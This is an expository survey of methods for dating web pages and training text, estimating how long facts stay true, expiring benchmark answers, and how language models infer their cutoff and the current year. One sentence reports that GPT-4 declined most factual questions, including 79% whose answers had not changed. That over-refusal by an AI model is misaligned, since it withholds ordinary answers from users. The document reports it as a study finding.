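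Errors in dating books are still measured in decades. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to date short passages so they could check whether language models imitating old prose sound right for the period. They used 2,000 passages from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s, with no author in both the training and test sets. The network assigns a probability to each of 36 ten-year periods. Its training target was a bell curve around the true date, with a standard deviation of 15 years, so near misses were penalized less than large errors.

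The network's error on unseen passages from 1831–1930 was 16.7 years. This figure scores the full distribution of probabilities over dates, and it equals the ordinary error in years only when a model puts all its probability on one date, so it is hard to compare with the 17 years that Kumar and colleagues report for short stories. The stories were also far longer, averaging about 14,000 words, while the network takes in at most 256 tokens.

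The clues in short passages can be subtle. An 1888 textbook describes the heartbeat as the "real cause" of blood flow, while text from a modern language model uses "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Underwood and colleagues check the network's date estimates against its estimates for genuine passages. If the network dates a passage meant to be from 1880 to 1907, they compare it with genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of 1880, since the network may date those too late as well. Anyone who uses a program to date documents could check its errors in the same way.

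Another method is to ask a general-purpose language model when a document was written. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on dating 1,054 works by known authors. The two GPT models did best, and Llama did well enough for the researchers to consider it a reasonable starting point. But a model may have memorized when a well-known work came out, which is no help with an undated web page.

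A text's wording also reflects when it was composed, whatever the age of the copy. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of Greek papyri, leaves literary works out of its dating test because a program would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language. On the web this can be an advantage, because an old article keeps its old vocabulary when another site republishes it.

These methods would be little help in dating the sentence "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge", where the only clue is a name. A program that had a record of Varga's term of office could place the sentence between 2019 and 2023, but that term is the valid time that the creation date was supposed to help it find.

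### Traces outside the page

*Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes Carbon Date, a program that estimates when a web page was created. It looks up the page's address in six sources and keeps the earliest date it finds, ignoring the page's text. Nobody can archive or share a page before it exists, so the earliest genuine record should be the closest to the page's creation.

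Carbon Date estimated that the site mementoweb.org dated from 30 September 2009, the date of the first archive copy and the earliest it found. The first tweet was from 9 November that year, and the Google date was 16 November. The first link from another page dated from January 2011 and the first shortened link from March 2011. The site's server gave a date of April 2012.

SalahEldeen and Nelson tested the program on 1,200 addresses whose creation dates they knew, 100 from each of twelve sources such as CNN, YouTube and WordPress. It found a date for 910 of them, or 75.9%, and the date was right to the day for 393, or 32.78%.

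| Source | Date used | Addresses it could date | Times it was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | When its crawler visited the page | 709 | 370 |
| Topsy, a search engine for tweets | First tweet containing the address | 632 | 236 |
| Web archives | First copy of the page | 578 | 152 |
| Bitly, a link shortener | First short link to the page | 554 | 96 |
| The page's own server | "Last-Modified" date | 134 | 53 |
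| Pages that link to it | First archived copy with the link | 180 | 3 |

Most of the test addresses came from the feeds and listings of popular sites. These pages were probably shared and crawled sooner than the average page, so the program would likely do worse on the web as a whole.

It would also do worse today. Topsy, which had supplied the second-largest number of closest dates, shut down in 2015. Google and Bitly still operate, but they decide what outside programs may look up. Anyone can still consult the public web archives and the servers' own dates. It is unclear how much accuracy was lost with Topsy. SalahEldeen and Nelson recalculated the total error with each source left out in turn, and they report that removing Topsy did the most damage. But in their figures, removing Topsy lowers the total error from 763 to 721, perhaps because fewer pages then had an estimate.

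### Dates from servers and publishers

A web server can send a "Last-Modified" date along with a page. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found that about 17% of successful responses included one. He compared these dates with the crawl times for pages that Common Crawl downloaded on two days in September 2023. The two times matched to the second in 53% of cases and were within three seconds of each other in 70%.

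Thompson concludes that the servers were generating these pages when the crawler requested them. The date is then accurate for the file but no help in dating the text, which may be years old. SalahEldeen and Nelson suspect instead that many servers are deliberately set up to give recent dates so that search engines keep coming back. Either way, if those two days were typical, only about one response in twenty (30% of 17%) has a Last-Modified date that could be informative.

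The publication date on the page itself is usually better. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), 87.2% of 7,553 pages used as sources for AI answers had a publication time. For 3,043 pages, that time was exactly midnight, which suggests that the publisher gave only a day. A day is precise enough to tell whether a page about a mayor predates an election, but not to order two reports from the same day.

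Published dates can also be wrong. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of two and a half missing weeks of a large database of world news, compares each article's stated publication time with the time an archive captured it. In 2.9% of the records, the capture came before the stated publication time. The program that extracted the date may have made a mistake, or the page may have changed after the capture, for example if the site replaced the original date with an "updated" date. Comparing the two times is an easy way to catch such errors.

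An accurate "updated" date can also mislead. If the Tarnbridge newspaper corrects a photo caption in its 2021 report and changes the date at the top to 2025, the sentence about Varga appears under the new date even though nobody has checked it since 2021.

### Asking an archive for a page as of a date

When an edited page has several archived copies, its parts can be dated separately. In 2007, Jatowt and colleagues did this by breaking a page into components and searching for the earliest archived copy that contained each one. With this method, the sentence about Varga would have one date and the corrected caption another. The true date of each part lies between the last copy without it and the first copy with it, so the precision depends on how often the archive saved the page.

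To search quickly, a program checks whether the middle copy contains the passage, discards half of the copies and repeats. SalahEldeen and Nelson used the same method to find when links first appeared on other pages. Even for CNN's front page, with more than 23,000 copies, they needed fewer than 15 steps. The method is reliable only if the passage stays on the page once it has appeared. If an editor removed it for a year and then restored it, the search might find the second appearance.

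Programs can retrieve archived copies of web pages through Memento, a protocol that Van de Sompel, Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2009. An ordinary web request gets the current version of a page. A Memento request adds an "Accept-Datetime" header with the date the user wants. The program sends this request to a service called a TimeGate, which redirects the program to an archived copy, normally the one closest to that date. The response includes a "Memento-Datetime" header with the time the archive captured the copy. A program can also request a TimeMap, which lists all the known copies of a page with their capture times.

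The copy closest to the requested date may have been made after it. Suppose an archive copied Tarnbridge council's home page on 1 November 2022 and 1 June 2023, and a program requests the version from 1 April 2023. The June copy is two months away and the November copy five, so the TimeGate returns the June copy, which names Paul Lind as mayor although he only took that office in May. A program that must exclude later information should use the TimeMap to pick the last copy made before the requested date.

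A capture time is not a creation date, and on many archived pages it doesn't apply to everything the reader sees. A web page usually consists of a main file plus separate images, frames and scripts, which a crawler may download at different times. When someone opens the archived page, the archive's software assembles it from the copies it has and labels the result with the capture time of the main file. A council page labelled November 2022 could therefore show Varga's name in the text next to a 2024 news panel about Mayor Lind, a combination that never appeared on the live web. Paris and colleagues cite work by Ainsworth and colleagues (2015) on this kind of inconsistency.

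The problem mostly doesn't affect training datasets, because developers usually extract text from the main file alone. It is more likely to affect an agent that opens archived pages in a browser, especially on sites where scripts load the text.

### Why training data is poorly dated

C4 is a training dataset of 365 million documents, made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the age of its text from the date the Internet Archive first recorded each address in a random sample of a million. The Archive had a date for only about 65% of C4's addresses. Of the estimated dates, 92% fell between 2011 and 2019, and a smaller but noticeable share of the text seemed to be 10 to 20 years old when it was crawled.

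The first archive date can be later or earlier than the date the text was written. A news report that is never changed after publication is older than its first archive copy, sometimes by many months, as Dodge and colleagues note. But if the Archive first copied a newspaper's front page in 1998, the method dates the page to 1998, even though C4 contains its headlines from April 2019. Carbon Date has the same weakness because it also dates the address rather than the text.

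A crawl date gives only the latest date a document could have been written. As Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) explain in *DHPLT*, a text downloaded in 2015 cannot be newer than 2015, but a page downloaded in 2024 may date from 2001. They still sorted web text in 41 languages into three periods by crawl date, because no other date was available for every page. This is good enough to show broad trends. In their English texts, "AI" is associated with video-game characters in 2011–2015 and with ChatGPT in 2024. Crawl dates are also enough for Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), who use them in *DATEDGPT* to filter training text and keep later information out of a model, but they cannot establish how old a particular statement is.

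*RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from repeated crawls of German university websites, shows how much old text a new crawl can contain. In the February 2013 crawl, 92.4% of the text on ordinary web pages was new to the archive. In the June 2025 crawl, 40.5% of the text on ordinary web pages was new, as was 8.3% of the text in PDF files. A developer who dated the 2025 crawl by its crawl date would give a 2025 date to a lot of text that the archive already contained word for word.

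A page can also first appear in an archive well after it was written. The crawls are about six months apart, and Paris and colleagues estimate that a crawl captures 46% of the pages within its reach. If each crawl did so independently, three in a row would miss 16% of those pages (0.54³).

Developers often discard a text's earlier dates when they remove duplicates before training, because the same text turns up in many crawls. *RedPajama* (2024) removed duplicates from the second version of its dataset by working from the newest crawl back to the oldest. For an article that stayed online unchanged from 2015 to 2020, this would keep the 2020 copy and discard the older ones, which were the best evidence of the article's age. *RefinedGAW* also stores each text only once, but it keeps a list of every crawl in which the text appeared.

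Removing exact duplicates doesn't catch copies with small differences, and many of these are old versions of the same page. Cheng, Marone and colleagues studied this in *Dated Data* (2024) using Wikipedia, where every past version of an article has a date. They collected monthly versions from 2016 to 2023 of about 5,000 heavily edited articles and searched several training datasets for similar documents. They matched each document to the month whose version could be turned into it with the fewest changes, and accepted the match only if less than a fifth of the text differed.

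The first RedPajama dataset included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models trained on it best predicted the wording of the articles' 2019 versions. Cheng and colleagues trace such mismatches to old text in new crawls and to near-copies that duplicate removal misses. The RefinedWeb dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Matching a copy to a dated original is more precise than guessing its date from its vocabulary, but it needs a full record of past versions, which few sites besides Wikipedia publish.

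## Estimating how long a statement will stay true

Suppose a program has stored the statement "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge", dated June 2021. To estimate the probability that she is still mayor, a statistical model needs both that date and information about how long mayors tend to stay in office.

### A constant rate of change

In the simplest model, a fact is equally likely to change at any moment, whatever has happened before. The model's only parameter is the change rate λ (lambda), the expected number of changes per unit of time. If people hold a post for four years on average, λ is 0.25 changes per year.

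To find the probability that nothing changes for t years, divide the t years into n short steps. The chance of a change in each step is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

For a post held for four years on average, the probability that the stored name is still right after 18 months is e^(−0.25 × 1.5) = e^(−0.375), or about 0.69. The half-life is ln 2/λ, or 2.8 years. It is shorter than the four-year average because a few people who stay very long pull the average up.

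In this model, someone who has already served six years is as likely to stay another 18 months as someone who started yesterday. This assumption is convenient because the program doesn't need to know when the current holder took office, but it is unrealistic for many posts.

Statisticians call a series of changes like this a Poisson process, and the best evidence that real changes can follow one comes from web pages. In his Stanford thesis, *Crawling the Web*, Cho (2001) used a daily crawl of 720,000 pages that he and Garcia-Molina had run in 1999. He picked out pages that changed every ten days on average and plotted the gaps between their changes. Short gaps were common and longer ones increasingly rare, in very nearly the proportions expected from a Poisson process. Pages that changed every 20 days gave a similar result. Because the crawl visited pages only once a day, it could not test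 this for pages that change very often. Cho's mathematics doesn't depend on what is changing, and he notes that it also applies to a single row in a database.

### Estimating the rate from occasional checks

A simple estimate of λ is the number of changes seen divided by the time spent watching. This estimate is too low if a program checks only occasionally, because two changes between visits look like one.

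In one of Cho's examples, a page changes once a week on average and a crawler visits every two weeks. The chance that a visit finds the page changed is 1 − e^(−2), or 0.86. Counting the visits that find a change therefore gives an estimate of 0.86 changes every two weeks, which is 57% below the true figure of 2. More visits at the same interval don't help, since they miss changes just as often.

Cho's correction uses the visits that found no change. If visits are separated by an interval I, the share that find no change should be about e^(−λI), so the change rate λ is about −ln(share)/I. When 70 of 100 visits find the page unchanged, this gives 0.36 changes per interval, while counting the visits that found a change gives 0.30. If every visit finds a change, the share is zero and the formula gives an infinite rate. Cho avoids this by adding 0.5 to both the number of visits that found no change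 and the total number of visits.

Visits often come at irregular intervals, as the copies in a web archive do. A change found after a short gap then carries more information than one found after a long gap. Cho gives the case of four visits in 20 hours, after gaps of 6, 4, 3 and 7 hours, in which the first and third found a change. A gap of t hours without a change has probability e^(−λt), and a gap with at least one change has probability 1 − e^(−λt). The probability of the whole record is the product:

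(1 − e^(−6λ)) × e^(−4λ) × (1 − e^(−3λ)) × e^(−7λ)

The best estimate, called the maximum likelihood estimate, is the λ that makes this product largest. Here it is about 0.133 per hour, or one change every 7.5 hours, while counting gives one every ten hours. The same calculation would work for an office-holder's name in archived copies that are years apart.

To test the correction for regular visits, Cho simulated a crawler that visited real pages once a week, using pages whose daily history he knew. For 83% of the pages, the corrected estimate was closer to the full record than the simple count was, and the average bias fell from over 35% to about 15%.

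Knowing when the latest change happened helps even more. For a page that changes weekly, five monthly visits give an estimate of the change rate that is 43% too low on average without these dates and less than 0.1% off with them. Web servers seldom supply reliable dates for changes, but for a public office, the start time in Wikidata records when the holder last changed.

With facts, the more common problem is seeing too few changes. If a program checks a post for three years and the same person still holds it, both the simple count and Cho's correction give a rate of zero, as if that person would never leave. One solution is to start from what is known about similar cases. Cho describes a method for deciding whether a page changes weekly or monthly. It begins with even odds. A change found after five days raises the probability of "weekly" to 0.77, and a second change after another five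 days raises it to 0.92. *Incremental Web Search*, a study of how to schedule crawlers, combines a page's history with its PageRank, a score that depends on the links pointing to the page. Pages with twice the PageRank changed about 28% more often. For a new mayor, a program could start from the rate at which mayors in general are replaced.

### Where a constant rate fails

*Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (Grimes and O'Brien, 2008) tested whether pages that change quickly do so at a constant rate. The study fetched 29,000 such pages every hour and analysed the 80% that had at least 500 successful fetches in a row. Among pages that changed about once a day, many changes came exactly 24 hours after the last one, which suggests automatic updates. Changes were also rarer at night and at weekends. Few pages strictly matched a constant-rate model, though only a small share differed from it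 significantly.

Facts can follow a schedule even more closely. Suppose Tarnbridge limits its mayors to a single four-year term, and a company stored Varga's name in March 2022. For September 2023, 18 months later, the constant-rate model gives a probability of 0.69 that she is still mayor. The true probability is zero, because her term ended in May 2023. If the company had stored the name in June 2019, the model would again give 0.69 after 18 months, when the right answer was close to 1. The model does much better on average, because across many towns with terms that began at different times, 62.5% of the stored names would still be right after 18 months (1 − 1.5/4). A model can therefore look well calibrated over many facts and still give useless estimates for individual ones.

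Laws and tax rules also change on stated dates. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Such an amendment names the rule it replaces and the day it takes effect, so a system that has the amendment doesn't need to estimate when the old rule will lapse, but must still work out which version applies. The nine models tested often failed to do this. The best averaged 68.5% across all tasks. When the prompt contained a version that did not apply on the date in question, the score for recognising this reached only 26.7%.

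Some facts cannot change, such as where the 1969 Woodstock festival took place. Suppose half the statements in a database are like this and the other half say who holds a post that changes hands every four years on average. The share still true after t years is then 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.25t), which is 0.84 after 18 months and never falls below one half. A program that can't determine which kind of statement it has can use how long the statement has stayed true as evidence. If it has stayed true for eight years, the probability that it is permanent is 0.88.

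A stored value can also become right again after going out of date. A town hall's winter opening hours are wrong in July and right again in December, and Sobhani and colleagues note that governments sometimes reverse their amendments. In such cases, the probability that the stored value is right is higher than the probability that nothing has changed. If a post alternates between two rivals at 0.25 changes a year, the probability that the stored name is right after 18 months is (1 + e^(−0.75))/2, or 0.74, while the probability that the post has not changed hands is 0.69.

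Most of these problems disappear if e^(−λt) gives way to a general survival function, S(t), the probability that a value lasts longer than t. Its curve starts at 1 and can have any shape as long as it never rises. For single-term mayors it stays near 1 for four years and then drops to zero, and for a group that includes permanent facts it levels off above zero. If a value has already lasted for a time a, the chance that it lasts a further t is

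S(a + t) / S(a)

The start date matters for every curve except the constant-rate one, where a cancels out.

Researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate S(t) from the start and end times in Wikidata, as long as they include people who are still in office. A survival function covers only the time until a value first changes, so for values that can return, researchers also need to estimate how often they do.

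### Predicting duration from the statement itself

A system with no record of past changes can still use a fact's wording to estimate roughly how long it will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023) trained models to do this in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. In their example, estimating how long LeBron James will play for his current team requires knowing that he is a basketball player and that basketball players often change teams every few years.

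The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about 11,700 facts with dates from Wikidata and about 24,000 news sentences that mention a duration, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement, and the model learned to predict the missing duration. They tested it on 322 questions from SituatedQA, a collection of real search queries whose answers depend on the date.

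The best model's average error was 8.2 years, compared with 10.6 years for a program that always guessed the average duration. But one version came within three years of the truth for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for the constant guess, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. Training on the news sentences alone worked well for everyday events, such as a college tour, but less well for facts such as which team a player is on.

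Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to adjust the confidence of two question-answering systems that had learned from 2018 data and had to answer as of 2021. They multiplied a system's confidence in each answer by the predicted probability that the fact would last at least three years. For example, a confidence of 0.8 in a fact with a 40% chance of lasting that long became 0.32. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which would be zero for a perfectly calibrated system.

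| Adjustment to confidence | T5, answering from its weights | DPR, retrieving from 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had really changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The duration model cut the error roughly in half, but most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall. For DPR, applying the same reduction to every answer achieved nearly 90% of the improvement. For T5, the adjustment did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. These results come from one three-year gap and only 322 questions. Zhang and Choi also left out when each answer became true, so their adjustment uses S(t) instead of the correct S(a + t)/S(a).

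They also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. Like the BERT results, this result is now dated, but it shows why a test of caution should include facts that stay the same.

Other researchers have tried to predict how long ordinary sentences stay valid, which is often a matter of hours. *Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to 2012, when Takemura and Tajima sorted tweets into "read now", "read later" and "expired". In 2019 Almquist and Jatowt predicted how long each sentence would stay valid, choosing from fixed classes such as hours, days and weeks. Wenzel and Jatowt (2024) studied how context changes that period. For example, "I'm waiting for my train" will probably stay true longer if the next message mentions a strike.

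*Chronocept* replaces the classes with a curve. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 1,254 single sentences and 524 longer passages, and eight engineering students drew a curve for each to show when it would be valid. Three numbers set a curve's position in time, its width and its lean to one side. The time axis is logarithmic, so it fits both minutes and decades. The curve for one passage, about people discussing a philosophical concept, is positioned at about 45 minutes. The average position for the single sentences corresponds to about three hours, so the data has little to do with facts like the name of a mayor.

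The students' curves agreed closely, with scores of 0.84 and 0.89 out of 1 for the two sets, although the researchers had discarded cases where the annotators could not resolve their disagreements. The best trained model explained only about 13% of the variation in the three numbers, and linear regression did worse than always guessing the average.

The definition of the curve is also inconsistent. Goel and colleagues define its height as the probability that the statement is valid at that moment, but they treat the area under it between two times as the probability that the statement is valid throughout. That area grows as the interval gets longer, while the probability of staying valid throughout can only shrink. The curve is therefore not a survival function, and a system should not use it as one. The curve also has a single peak, so it cannot represent seasonal facts, and the dataset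 has no label for statements that are always true.

### Whether models distinguish changeable from fixed facts

A language model might already treat changeable facts differently without special training. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested this on six models in *MuLan*, expecting changeable facts to be easier to update. They found that the models' confidence, internal representations and responses to updates differed consistently between changeable and unchanging facts. Using DynamicQA, their dataset of 5,689 questions, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about updating, finding that models were harder to persuade when a fact was changeable.

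Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* and confirmed both results. In the MuLan test, the model is asked to imagine a new value for a fact and then complete a sentence about it. Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, adopted the new value for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed ones. In the DynamicQA test, the model reads a passage containing a substitute answer. Llama 2 Chat followed the passage for 58% of changeable facts and 73% of fixed ones.

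Dey and colleagues applied each test to the other study's data. Changeable facts from MuLan were easier to update by either measure, while those from DynamicQA were harder to update in three of the four models. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of facts. MuLan takes its changeable facts from Wikidata relations whose values differ over time. DynamicQA infers changeability from the number of Wikipedia edits, but an edit may only correct an error or swap in a synonym, and 1,369 of its 2,495 "temporal" facts had an edit count of two, one more than the static facts. DynamicQA also uses relations such as a film's director, which doesn't change after the film is released.

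MuLan's labels are more convincing, but its finding that changeable facts are easier to update does not hold for every model. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the difference was clear only in the middle one. In the smallest and largest, the update rates for changeable and fixed facts were within one percentage point of each other.

The finding on confidence held up better. On the MuLan data, all seven models that Dey and colleagues tested were less accurate and less confident on changeable facts than on facts with a single fixed answer. The models may represent changeability in some way, but low confidence would also result from training text that gives several answers to the same question, such as the names of different mayors. Either way, low confidence is a poor guide to how long a fact will stay true, since a model can have equally low confidence about an obscure fact that never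 changes.

### Answer keys that expire

Researchers test models on questions with stored answers, which go out of date, so an old test can rank an outdated model above a current one. In the SituatedQA questions that Zhang and Choi used, 157 of 322 answers changed between 2018 and 2021. The same T5 model scored 36.0% against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against the 2021 answers. A model that knew every correct answer in 2021 would have scored only about 51% against the 2018 answers, while one that had memorised the 2018 answers would have scored 100%.

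The constant-rate model gives a rough estimate of how quickly answers expire. If 165 of 322 answers are still right after three years, λ is ln(322/165)/3, or 0.22 a year, and only about 17% of the 2018 answers would still be right in 2026. The real share is probably higher, because the most changeable answers expire first and the rest last longer. SituatedQA's questions were also chosen because their answers depend on time, so a smaller share of the answer key would expire in a general test with many permanent facts. But even a few per cent could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

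Most datasets of questions about time are still fixed snapshots, according to Piryani and colleagues. RealTimeQA and FreshQA receive periodic updates, which take a lot of work, and PATQA tries to automate such updates. RecencyQA, from 2026, labels questions by how often their answers change and whether that frequency depends on context. Estimates of how long answers will stay true could help maintainers decide which to recheck first. Maintainers could also add dates to some questions. The answer to "Who was mayor of Tarnbridge in June 2021?" won't change, but the question doesn't test whether a model knows who is mayor now.

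## What language models take the current year to be

A system needs both the valid time and the query time to tell whether "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge" is stale. A language model has no clock, so unless developers put today's date in its input, it must infer the date from its weights, which reflect text up to the training cutoff, and any clues in the user's message. Researchers have measured how recent a model's information is and what year its output implies, and some have tried to change that year.

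### Inferring a cutoff from outside

Many developers publish a training cutoff, but they don't intend it for precise tests, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date, and some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff. The release date is a firmer limit, since a model can't have learned from text written after its release. But a developer can still add later information through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

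Cheng and colleagues, who matched copies of Wikipedia articles to their dated versions, estimate the cutoff from how well a model predicts each version. Their measure is perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions give lower values. Suppose a model gives "Varga" a probability of 0.6 and "Lind" 0.1 at the point where an article names Tarnbridge's mayor. The version that names Lind then has a higher perplexity, but only by about 0.35% over the 512 tokens that the researchers used. They therefore averaged perplexity over all their articles for each month and took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

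The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, which includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Their perplexity reached a sharp minimum for versions from that month. A version of one of these models trained without the duplicates had a less sharp, earlier minimum. Models trained on the first RedPajama dataset best predict the 2019 versions, and over 80% of the dataset's Wikipedia documents match versions from before 2023. The effective cutoff therefore reflects which version of a source dominates the training data, and that version may be years older than the latest text.

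Measuring perplexity requires a model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They hand-picked questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored how well each answer matched the correct one, from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

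To find where a model's knowledge drops off, they put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that splits the series into segments with different averages. The usual version adds up the squared distances of the scores from their segment's average, adds a fixed penalty for each break, and chooses the split with the lowest total. For example, the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a sum of squared distances of 6 as one segment and 1.5 with a break in the middle, so the algorithm adds the break if the penalty is below 4.5.

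xAI's Grok 4 had breaks in November 2024 and January 2025, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only one break, in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Scores can also drop because a model was trained to decline questions about recent events, regardless of what it has learned about them. Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its cutoff, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately.

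Asking a model for its cutoff is much less reliable. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021. That was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from text by or about GPT-3.5.

### Several cutoffs in one model

Some models have more than one break. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff is January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of newer text.

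Partial cutoffs may have other causes. Each source in the training data can end at a different date, so a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might have learned its tax rules from a 2022 text. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are likely to be thinly covered.

The training history of individual models probably doesn't explain all the breaks. *LLMLagBench* reports a break on either 19 or 26 February 2023 for eleven models from nine companies. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting their main data in the same fortnight. They may have relied on the same public crawls, or the questions may get harder at that point, although Grok 4 has no break there.

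The cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on monthly US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar figures. It excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the rest, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after mid-2021. On news questions, the breaks in its accuracy came in February and September 2023, and its stated cutoff is December 2023. A model probably needs to see an exact monthly figure many times to retain it, and few people write about a month's oil price after that month ends.

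### Reading the year from verb tense

A model's grammar also implies a current year. After "In 1960 there", the next word is probably "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is probably "will". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to define what they call the associative current year. For each year y, they add up the model's probabilities for "was" and "were", and separately for "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first in which the second total is larger:

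P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

Suppose the past forms have a total probability of 0.6 for 2022 and 0.4 for 2023, and the other forms have 0.3 for 2022 and 0.5 for 2023. The tense-based year is then 2023. On average, the five words account for over 90% of the probability.

In their second task, they ask for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average the answers to get the stated year.

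The researchers compared the tense-based year with the training cutoffs of 13 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The average error was 0.85 years. Four models matched the cutoff year, eight were one or two years early, and one was a year late. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, even though one model's estimate was January 2029, five years too late.

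Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. It was six months off for the five older models, which have cutoffs in 2020. Nearly all of the difference comes from the eight newer models, where it was about four years off. But the method estimates which version of Wikipedia a model learned best, so an early date is correct if most of the training copies were old. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, the best-predicted Wikipedia version is from May 2019, the break on news questions is in March 2023, and the tense-based estimate is April 2023.

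In all these comparisons, a model does well if its year matches its training cutoff, but users need the actual date. Suppose a developer releases a model six months after its cutoff and people use it at a steady rate over the next two years. The average question then arrives 18 months after the cutoff, so a model that gives its cutoff year as the current year will usually be wrong.

The researchers got similar shifts in tense with six other wordings and with sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2021". But the effect seems to need an explicit year. When the prompt named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", four versions of the OLMo 2 model favoured the past tense even for events after their 2023 cutoff.

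### Where each year comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of general text, and sometimes then a smaller, better-quality selection. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. OLMo 2 is useful for studying these stages because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the model's training data and intermediate versions.

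The tense-based year comes from pretraining. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, it was 2021 after training on the general text and 2023 after training on the better-quality selection. To see whether word counts could explain this, van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. The counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

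The small model gave a consistent answer for the current year only after fine-tuning. After pretraining, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data, and the average probability it assigned to its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, to separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of the years in the examples. The new model consistently gave 2021. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the model's answers consistent, but the years in the examples also influenced which year it gave.

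The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the computation. The researchers gave the larger OLMo 2 model prompts such as "In 1960, there" and replaced one component of its internal numbers with the same component from a prompt with another year. They found a component whose replacement could switch the verb's tense across much of the network. Replacing a random component gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the same share in which the tense should not have changed. The component they found seems to mark whether a year is past, rather than store the current year.

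For the outright question, they switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question, and the most important position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with dates.

### Trying to move the year

The simplest way to update a model's year is to state it in the system prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on examples with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then tested it with 2023 replaced by each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the prompt for 94.6% of the 351 years, but its tense-based year matched for only 1.7%. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

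The 1.7% match rate, or six of the 351 target years, understates how useful the method is for ordinary updates. Most of those years are far from any date on which someone would use the model. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only those twelve targets could match, and half of them did. A developer who needs to move a model from 2023 to 2026 cares much more about that range than about 1900 or 2250.

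The results also differ between models, and larger models were not consistently better. With the system prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B stated the right year every time, and its tense-based year was right 53.3% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B also stated the right year every time, but its tense-based year was right only 1.1% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 4B did better on the tense-based year (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%).

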